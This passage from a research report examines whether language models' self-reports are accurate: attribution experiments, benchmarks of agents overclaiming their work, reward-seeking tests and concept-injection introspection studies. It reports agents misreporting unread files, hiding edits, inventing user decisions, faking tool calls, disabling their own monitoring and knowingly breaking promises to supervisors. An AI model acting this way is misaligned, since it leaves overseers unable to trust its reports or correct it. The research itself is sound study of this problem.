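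Models gave way far more often when Wu argued with them. In a separate condition, Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen but said that the other was much better. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched in 91.4 percent of cases, even though these models could often recall their choice.

The sample also limits how far the results generalise. It included GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Google's Flash models, all smaller and cheaper than the same companies' leading models.

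### Keeping an answer because it is one's own

The label on an answer can also affect how firmly a model defends it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and let it answer again. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

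Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5 percent when it was hidden. Its confidence also rose when the answer was visible, although this added no new information about the city. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer when it was visible.

The difference almost disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2 percent of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. Seeing the answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the conversation presented it as Gemma's own.

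Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma may have treated its own answer as evidence that it had known something, and may also tend to stay consistent with what it has already said. But if the first explanation were enough, an answer from a similar model should have influenced Gemma too.

The researchers also tested whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer without using the question. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma rejected the planted answer in 74.5 percent of cases, but rejected its real answers in only 8.8 percent, so it was clearly using the question. Yet in about a quarter of cases, it kept an obviously wrong answer that it had never given. Some of these cases were probably due to the advice, which supported the wrong answer in some conditions.

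In another version, the cities were fictional and all the information Gemma needed was in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before, so it doesn't arise simply because models give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training.

These experiments measured what models did with an answer, not what they said about having written it. They matter for reports of control because they show that a label can change how a model treats the same text. If someone plants an answer in the model's turn, the model may defend the answer as well as claim to have written it.

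### Describing a method the model did not use

A model may give a reconstructed account even when its activations contain a better one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated that the total was near 92, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. The model combined these results to get 95, rather than working through the digits from right to left.

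When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also checked the computation in that conversation and found the same parts active, so Claude hadn't switched methods.

According to the researchers, Claude learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. Its training text contained many explanations by people who carry the 1, and it learned to produce similar ones. Training also shaped the circuits that do the sum, but nothing required the explanations to match them.

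This is a single, simple example, and people can't describe how they retrieve 6 + 9 from memory either. It is still informative because the researchers had independent evidence of the method the model used. Unlike in the secret-number game, where the model had made no choice to report, here it used a real process but described a more familiar one.

### Testing whether a stated reason matters

Nobody has traced the computation behind most of the choices that models explain. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used a test that needs only the model's answers. Small open models read short profiles of several candidates, such as films, and chose one. They then named a candidate they had rejected and said what its profile lacked. If the lack of that fact really counted against the candidate, adding it to the profile should make the model more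 likely to choose that candidate.

Some of the reasons were false before the test began, because in about 32 percent of the specific complaints the profile already contained the fact that the model reported as missing.

In one of the remaining cases, Llama-3.1-8B said it had rejected *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. It didn't switch when he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, so in this case the stated reason predicted what would change the model's choice.

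Across all the questions, the evidence was mixed:

- With three models and four candidates, there were about 380 usable questions. In 25 of them, only the relevant sentence made the model choose the rejected candidate, and in 7, only the irrelevant one did. This difference remained significant after Rastogi corrected for the number of tests.
- With three other models, the counts were 10 and 6, too few to show a difference.
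- With the original models and six candidates, the counts were 32 and 15, and the difference did not survive the correction.

The clearest result came from a change unrelated to the model's stated reason. In the test with six candidates, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence to the profile of either the rejected candidate or one the model had not mentioned. The model switched only to the rejected candidate in 36 cases and only to the unmentioned one in 9. The rejected candidate may have been the model's second choice, in which case almost any change to that profile could have made the model switch.

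The relevant sentences also read less like padding than the controls did, and they mentioned other candidates more often. When Rastogi looked only at the sentence pairs most similar in fluency, the main effect weakened and was no longer significant.

Rastogi leaves open what caused the original choice. Even a clear effect would not have shown that the stated reason caused it, because each retest was a new decision in a new conversation. A model could also invent a reason afterwards that still predicted its later choices, because the same preferences influence both the reason and the choices. A reason can also matter without being decisive, so a model that still rejects the candidate may have been telling the truth.

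### When rereading is the right method

People who find models' reports useful can accept most of this evidence but deny that it is a problem. Someone who wants to know whether they sent an email last March should check their sent messages instead of trusting their memory. Similarly, a model asked whether it ran a test should look for the call in its transcript. An answer it reconstructs from a complete record is likely to be more accurate than one it bases on a faint trace in its activations.

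Shkolnikov's results support this reply. Once a choice was in the conversation, the models recovered it almost perfectly, even if sampling had produced it. They failed when the transcript contained no choice. Claude's case is similar, because its transcript contained the sum but not the steps that produced it.

This also suggests the remedy of having the model record its decision before it acts. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* already noted that a chatbot could play twenty questions properly if it wrote down the object it had chosen in a hidden monologue. Baldelli and colleagues restored models' consistency by giving them a private written memory that persisted between turns. Keeping all of a model's private reasoning also works in principle, but the text soon becomes very long, so they recommend a shorter memory that the model updates.

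A written decision makes a model's later report easier to check, but it doesn't prove that the decision caused the model's behaviour. The model could write down one reason and act on another.

The reply also needs an exception for inaccurate records. If a caller has prefilled an answer, rereading it carefully may only make the model more confident that it wrote the words.

Reconstruction explains less when a model contradicts an accurate record that is available to it. In Wu's experiment, six models accepted false attributions at appreciable rates even though their real choices were still in the conversation. Agents also sometimes claim to have finished work when a careful reading of their own transcripts would show that they had not.

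## The view that reports follow what training rewards

A poor record can't explain why an agent claims to have finished work when its own transcript shows that it didn't. Another view is that models' reports follow what training rewards. Post-training shapes a model's reports of what it did, just as it shapes its other outputs. If people and programs give higher scores to answers that look successful, the model will learn to claim success.

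On this view, a model's reports can be unreliable no matter how much it can detect about itself. *Latent Introspection* found a clear internal signal of tampering that did not show up in the model's replies. Training that rewards apparent success could create a similar gap between what an agent could find out about its own work and what it tells the user. If so, most false reports should overstate success, and they should become more or less common when developers change what they reward.

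### Checking reports against the files an agent read

To measure how often agents report work they did not do, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench at the organisation Tara Research. It consists of five tasks in which an agent has to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
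- reviewing the security of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- turning a software team's backlog into a plan for its next few weeks (519 documents)

All the tasks were feasible. The largest set of files filled only 76 percent of the commercial models' smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The prompts did not pressure the agents or tell them to cheat, and they asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their review.

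Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models, each in its maker's command-line program, and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

The test for having read a file was very lenient. An agent passed if its tools returned a single line of the file that appeared in no other file, whether it opened the file or a search happened to return that line. Lines read by subagents, which are helpers that the agent starts itself, counted too. An agent could therefore see one line of each of the 240 proofs and still count as having read them all. This meant that an agent that worked by targeted searches would not count as overclaiming just because it had skimmed.

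When an agent had left files unread, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of those files. It recorded whether the agent had admitted not reading them all, not mentioned it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading in either of the last two cases.

An agent's claim to have read every file can be checked against what its tools returned, without working out what the agent believed or wanted. If the tools never returned a line from one of the files, the claim is false, whether the agent was confused or lying and however good its brief is.

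### What the agents claimed

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs, and the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of them. The table shows how each model reported its incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
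| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
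| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention what it had missed, so it would look like the most honest model if we counted only explicit false claims. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but when it had missed something, that description was wrong more than half the time.

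Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, to see whether false claims hid anything important. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had read every file. They probably missed more because they had read less, not because they made a false claim. Agents reported 83.2 percent of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, and only 1.8 percent when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 percent, but they had warned their users.

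The lenient test also misses some false reports. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where the model approved it, the model had corrected the faulty step without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model had read the file, so a measure of unread files would not detect this.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to use subagents or to do all the work themselves. Models gave misleading reports in about 31 percent of runs with subagents, compared with 46 percent without, because they left far fewer reviews incomplete (195 out of 600, compared with 342). But among the incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports was higher with subagents, at 93.8 percent compared with 80.7 percent.

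The rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### False reports in ordinary use

Developers noticed this behaviour well before OverclaimBench. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. The model had no laptop, so the claim can't have come from misreading a record of using one.

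Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for false reports in 20,574 real coding sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and kept 16,118 that the conversation clearly supported. In 22.58 percent of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload or a test had succeeded when the next turn showed that it had failed.

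This figure is a share of developers' objections, not of sessions, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. The share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even though objections became rarer overall. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than honest reporting. But the rise was not statistically significant within either command-line or code-editor sessions. False reports were more common in command-line sessions, which made up a growing part of the data, so some of the rise may come from the shift towards command-line use.

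Transluce's own field study, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), covered 8,600 sessions, many of them from a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used. It found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of the public sessions. Overselling counted as severe if a false or unsupported claim was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. In one session, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. After each one, the agent recorded a specific decision and attributed it to the user. It saved these decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

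An agent can also falsely deny its own actions. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent told its user that it had not made a change that it had made.

### How training could teach overclaiming

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually an automated process that scores the model's attempts. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this could lead to overclaiming. If the grader scores mainly the final report, it may give a confident claim of success a higher score than an honest account of what is missing, and training would then penalise the honest account.

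Another possibility is that the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Claiming success and achieving it would then have earned the same reward, and the difference would appear only on tasks where the work is laborious but the claim is still easy to make. Developers whose graders accept false reports need to let them check the transcript, while developers whose tasks are too easy need harder ones.

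According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI has since trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in training models to confess to shortcuts. The three GPT-5.6 models, which came out after the training on impossible tasks, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Nobody tested a version without that training, which might have done worse. But learning to admit that a task is impossible evidently isn't enough to make a model admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

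In a more specific case, OpenAI traced one of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviours to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to a company post quoted by the forum user Jayjader. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator and then act as if it had searched the web. OpenAI found that this accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour in deployment. This evidence is unusually direct because OpenAI knew what it had rewarded by mistake and could recognise the result.

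### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested the proposed cause. The experiment used copies of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. If this kind of training teaches a model to pursue its grader's approval, then changing the model's beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour more in later copies than in earlier ones.

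They changed these beliefs by training the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy from them.

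Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Copy of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

For their other comparisons, Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move:

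$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the rate when the grader supposedly rewards finishing, and $R_2$ is the rate when it supposedly rewards honesty. On this scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early copy to about 4.2 in the late one.

Over training, o3's promise-breaking came to depend more on what the model believed the grader rewarded. This doesn't mean that training made o3 break more promises. The late copy broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewarded finishing as it had before seeing any documents, and the early copy broke it much less often after either set of documents.

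Later copies might also just be better at absorbing documents. To check this, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did when its preference conflicted with someone else's. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the later copies behaved much like the earlier ones, although better absorption should have affected these conflicts too.

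A second test came closer to misreporting one's work than breaking a promise does, because the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report to avoid bad consequences for itself. The late copy's behaviour again depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Still, all this evidence comes from a single training run, and from copies that had not yet had the safety training that a released model gets. The results make it more plausible that training causes overclaiming, but Højmark and colleagues did not measure overclaiming.

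### Confusion, imitation, overselling or deceit

Training is only one possible explanation when an agent gives a false account of finished work. The agent may have lost track of what it did. It may be imitating human workers' reports, since its training text presumably contains many confident statements that a job is done and few lists of the files an auditor never opened. It may have learned in post-training to oversell its work. Or it may represent the claim as false and make it to mislead.

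A report can be both oversold and deceitful, because a model could learn to deceive through training. In deceit, the model uses the information that its claim is false, whereas in overselling alone it reports confidently without using that information. For each pair of explanations, the table lists an observation that would help to tell them apart.

| Explanations | Observation that would separate them | Has anyone made it? |
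|---|---|---|
| Lost track or imitation | Whether false claims stop when the agent sees a list of its unread files just before reporting | Not on OverclaimBench |
| Lost track or overselling | Whether agents also understate their work, as confused ones should | Not on OverclaimBench |
| Lost track or deceit | Whether the agent's reasoning registers the gap before it claims there is none | In individual sessions |
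| Imitation or overselling | Whether false claims change with reinforcement learning or with what it rewards | For GPT-5.1's web searches, and indirectly for o3 |
| Imitation or deceit | Whether the claim depends on who the agent expects to check it | Only for related behaviour, by changing o3's beliefs about its grader |
| Overselling or deceit | Whether the model's claim contradicts what it says when it has nothing to gain | For factual questions, but not for agents' accounts of their work |

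An agent that skipped four proofs out of 240 may well have lost count, but this explanation is less believable for an agent that skipped most of them. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3 percent of all their episodes to agents losing earlier context, although they could not determine the cause of about 48 percent of the false reports.

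Confusion is more plausible when an agent delegates, because it has to rely on what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. OverclaimBench also can't show how one-sided the errors are, because it put every run that had read all the files into one category without recording whether the agent had wrongly described its review as partial.

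Imitation of human writing fits the faulty proofs well. The model described the proof it expected and the careful check that people usually claim to have made, much as Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers another way. But all twelve models learned from human writing, and they differed widely in how they reported gaps in their work. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10 percent of its incomplete runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 74 percent. Differences in post-training could explain this more easily than imitation of a habit shared by human workers, although the models also ran in different programs. GPT-5.1 used a browser as a calculator and passed this off as research, which is not a familiar habit of human workers either. It seems to have learned this from the reward.

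The best evidence of deceit is reasoning in which a model acknowledges that what it is about to do is deceptive. After learning that its grader rewarded finishing, the late copy of o3 wrote of its plan, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then carried out the plan. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often. The 1.8 percent in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* doesn't give that frequency either, because it includes both cases where the agent's reasoning showed that it knew better and cases where the agent invented something and left no sign of what it believed.

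Some agents have gone further and tampered with the record of their actions. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of tool calls faked by agents that expected a scorer to read the transcripts. Confusion can't easily explain the faking. A transcript is therefore good evidence of what an agent did only if the agent couldn't alter it.

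*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a more systematic way to separate deceit from error. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. The paper reports that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A similar test for agents would copy a session just before the final report and ask the copy, neutrally, which files it had not opened. If the copy answered correctly while the original claimed a complete review, the information was available to the original. However, the copy might have found the answer by rereading the transcript, which the original may never have done. To show deceit, a researcher would also need evidence from the original's reasoning or activations that, when it wrote the report, it recognised that it had left files unopened.

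Of the four explanations, learned overselling accounts for the most evidence, but models sometimes understate what they did. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 who had done its successful repair work, it denied doing most of it. Post-training may also reward caution when someone asks a model directly about authorship. But if defenders of this view can explain any error by supposing that some reward favoured it, the view predicts nothing. Researchers can test it only where they know what training rewarded, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1, or where they can change the reward and see whether the reports change.

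## How to tell whether a report reads the model's state

On all three views, models misreport what they did. The views differ on whether a report ever depends on the internal state it describes, or only on the visible text and habits from training. A report could be correct in either case, so researchers need criteria for what counts as reading a state, and experiments in which the rival explanations predict different answers.

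### What counts as introspection

Lindsey sets four requirements for an introspective report:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It is causally grounded, so a different state would have led to a different report.
3. The influence is internal. A model that notices its own strange replies and concludes that someone has tampered with it doesn't qualify.
4. The model represents the state as a state of its own before putting it into words. Lindsey calls this metacognitive representation.

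To explain the last requirement, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It might answer "I am thinking about love" because the stimulation has made "love" the likeliest word to finish the sentence. The answer would be correct and would depend on the stimulation, but the model need not have registered anything about itself. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement.

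*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) uses a looser definition. It requires only that the report describe an internal state accurately and that some causal process link the state to the report. But *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that whether a report meets this definition depends largely on which causal processes count.

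*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever. Their temperature caused the reading, and the reading caused the report, but they learned of the fever from the thermometer, as anyone else in the room could.

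Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to yield information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is necessary because an outsider with full access to the activations and unlimited computing power could work out anything the model could.

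They applied this test to reports of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether their temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models that read the same sentences, and no better than chance.

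Temperature is unusually hard to report, though, because the sampler applies it after the network has computed its scores. The network could at best infer it from how unlikely its own words were. A model that fails this test might still be able to report a plan, which the network does compute.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of privileged access that is easier to apply. A model has privileged access to information when it can reach that information because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output text cannot reliably recover it. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" meets this condition.

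### How a report can bypass the state

A report can change along with the state without depending on it. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, distinguish two possible causal chains:

- In a grounded report, the intervention changes the state, and the changed state then changes the report.
- In causal bypassing, the intervention changes the state and also changes the report by a separate route. The report comes out correct, but it would have been the same if the state had stayed as it was.

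Suppose a model trained on examples of risky choices says, when asked, that it likes risk. Its answer may draw on whatever now drives its choices, or the training may have separately taught it to take risks and to describe itself as risk-seeking. Morris and Plunkett quote an earlier study of this kind whose authors acknowledged they couldn't tell which had happened. People can also describe their own states correctly without consulting them. For example, someone who has read that people generally use a certain mental shortcut may correctly say, on that basis alone, that they are using it.

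The difference matters to an overseer because a report that bypasses the model's state stays accurate only while the model's behaviour and its description of itself change together. In an unfamiliar situation, the behaviour might change without the description changing.

Bypassing also happens in practice. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report how active one of their own neurons had been at a particular word, which researchers can check exactly. After ordinary training on correct answers, the reports closely followed the neuron's natural values. But when the researchers replaced the value while the model was running, reports on neurons in late layers, at words some way before the question, followed the new values no better than chance. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity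 from other signals that usually accompanied it.

Training the models on replaced values as well fixed most of this, although the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training. Tang, Kim and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it follows both natural and replaced values, whereas concept injection tests only artificial ones. A model that follows only replaced values may be detecting that something is odd, without being able to read the same signal in normal operation.

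### Asking a model whether it has an injected thought

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that an experiment by Lindsey avoided the problem. Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. He counted a trial as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept, named it correctly, and stayed coherent.

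Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. When nothing was injected, the released Claude models claimed to detect an injection in none of 100 trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Some failures were odd, such as this answer when the "ocean" pattern was injected: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

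The "yes" is the important part of the answer. The ocean pattern makes the model more likely to say "ocean" whether or not it has detected anything, so naming the concept is weak evidence of detection. But the pattern has no obvious connection with the idea of being injected, so it's hard to see how it could directly make the model more likely to say "yes".

A reader of Morris and Plunkett's post suggested how a steered model might say yes without reading its own state. The reader compared the model to a playwright who has bet $1,000 that they can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain surgery. When the surgeon asks whether the patient feels anything, the playwright has the patient say yes, because the patient can then describe an aardvark. A model steered towards oceans might likewise say yes so that it can then talk about oceans. Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and amended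 their post.

Lindsey then changed the question so that a model could say it detected nothing and still talk about a concept of its choice, such as the ocean. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials, which makes the playwright explanation less likely. He had also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was clearly no, and this did not make the model say yes more often.

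*Introspection or entropy?* offers a simpler explanation for open models, which is that injection makes a model less certain and so narrows the gap between "yes" and "no". Lindsey's unrelated questions are evidence against this explanation for Claude only if Claude was about as sure of its answers to them as it was of having no injected thought.

### Detecting thoughts in another model

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two very large open models, with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported detecting an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 percent. Neither did so in a few dozen trials without injection.

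They then added a control that Lindsey had not used. While injecting a concept into a model, they showed it a conversation between a researcher and a fictional model, and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into the fictional model. The conversation contained no evidence either way. When the injection was at certain layers, many in number, the models said yes about as often as they did when asked about themselves. At those layers, a model's "yes" about itself is poor evidence of introspection, because injection seems to make the model say yes to any question about injected thoughts.

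At other layers, the models said yes much more often about themselves than about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, the authors took this as evidence of direct access to internal states, but they have since lost confidence in that reading. They had asked about the other model in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a prompt of similar length, its detection rate at early layers fell to about the level for the other model. With a short prompt about another model, the rate rose but often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself. Part of the gap was therefore due to prompt length, and it's uncertain what the rest shows.

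Injection also made Qwen agree with stranger claims. At one setting, in 29 percent of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported that a thought had been injected into itself more often than it made either of these claims.

Lederman and Mahowald think models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't reliably detect what it is. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in about three quarters of 4,733 cases. If it had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled the right answer. Stopping the injection before the reply began left detection almost unchanged but made Qwen mention the concept much less often, especially at later layers. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the continuing injection needed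 time to make Qwen produce the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which an invented explanation accompanies a real signal. A detector of this kind could flag "bread" as out of place in a model's answer, but it could not identify what the model had been going to output instead.

### What the detector responds to

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how one open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injected concepts. By default, certain features in its later layers, which the researchers call gates, push the answer towards "No". An injected concept activates a very large number of weaker features in earlier layers, and these reduce the gates' activity. When the researchers set the gates back to the values they had without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

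The circuit does more than make Gemma more likely to say "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, Gemma should have detected at most one of the two injections, but it detected both in 23.3 percent of pairs. Lindsey is one of the authors, so this isn't independent support for his earlier result, but it is strong evidence against a general bias.

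The same study supports the view that post-training shapes what models say about themselves. Removing Gemma's learned tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 percent. Many of its earlier denials apparently came from a habit of speech, even though the model had a usable signal.

But the signal may not be specific to injection. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the researchers gave the models three answers to choose from (manipulated prompt, manipulated activations or no manipulation), Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no manipulation".

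Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score at detecting injections would not prove that a model represents its own states metacognitively. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some measure of its activations passed a threshold. It would detect injections reliably and for the right causal reason without representing its own state as a state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of a real self-report. Its model had to report the position of an injection, and when the researchers switched off a gating step, supplying the position directly did not restore the report. The report therefore involved more than translating the position directly into words, though having such a gate falls far short of having a concept of oneself.

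*Latent Introspection* makes a better case that models retain the content of an injection. The researchers removed the injection before asking about it, then looked at which of nine concepts Qwen2.5-Coder-32B favoured in its later layers. With the best prompt, the model's choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. The model almost always recovered "programming" and never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald accept that the information persists, but doubt that the process that detects injections can use it.

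Detection in that model also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a document that explained how models might access their earlier states raised the probability of a correct "yes" from 0.3 to 39.9 percent. But the model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained its weights, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done to it.

For some models, then, there is decent evidence that the report "something is off" is grounded and internal. People usually mean more than this by introspection, but it may be enough to judge whether a word was intended, which needs only a signal of whether the word matches an earlier state.

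### Wegner's cues in a language model

Wegner's three cues (priority, consistency and exclusivity) all have counterparts in a model. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" tested priority and consistency by varying when he injected a concept and whether it matched the word.

The time limit on priority may not apply to language models, because it came from human short-term memory, whereas a model's cached results stay available for as long as the text does. Researchers could measure how many tokens can separate a plan from a word before the model stops reporting that it intended the word.

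A prompt can remove exclusivity by mentioning that someone else may have edited the reply, as the warnings in the study by Wang and colleagues did. Lindsey's question left this cue unchanged because it never mentioned another writer.

The comparison with people fails in several ways:

- A model has no motor signal. It receives its own tokens back through the same input as everyone else's. The closest equivalent is its surprise at each token, and it predicts other people's words too.
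- A model has a complete written record of the conversation. Wegner's participants could not replay what their hands had done.
- The final selection of each word happens outside the network, in the sampler.
- Other people can easily write in the model's voice, whereas Wegner needed an elaborate disguise to pass off a helper's hands as the participant's.
- Nobody has established that a model feels anything when it claims an act. Wegner's participants were rating a feeling, while a model's answer may be only an answer.

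Language models don't completely lack a motor signal. G. and Lindsey compared Llama's activations on its own turns with its activations on turns swapped in from a smaller model, in the same chat format. Llama represented surprise and uncertainty along almost entirely different directions in the two cases. Its activations therefore distinguish its own text from the other model's, although an unusual style alone might explain the difference.

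Training might also supply some of the missing feedback. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) argues that models can't report many internal facts because ordinary training never shows them those facts. He trained models to answer questions such as which of 256 "expert" subnetworks ranked highest for a given word, and they learned to. He compares this to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, because an observer can check the answer. Training models to have a similar signal for authorship would be more useful to overseers than testing again whether they already have one.

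### A test that crosses the cues

Each experiment so far has varied only one or two cues, and the models and questions differ between experiments. The design below would vary the cues together. It is this report's proposal, not a published experiment, and its predictions are inferences from the three views.

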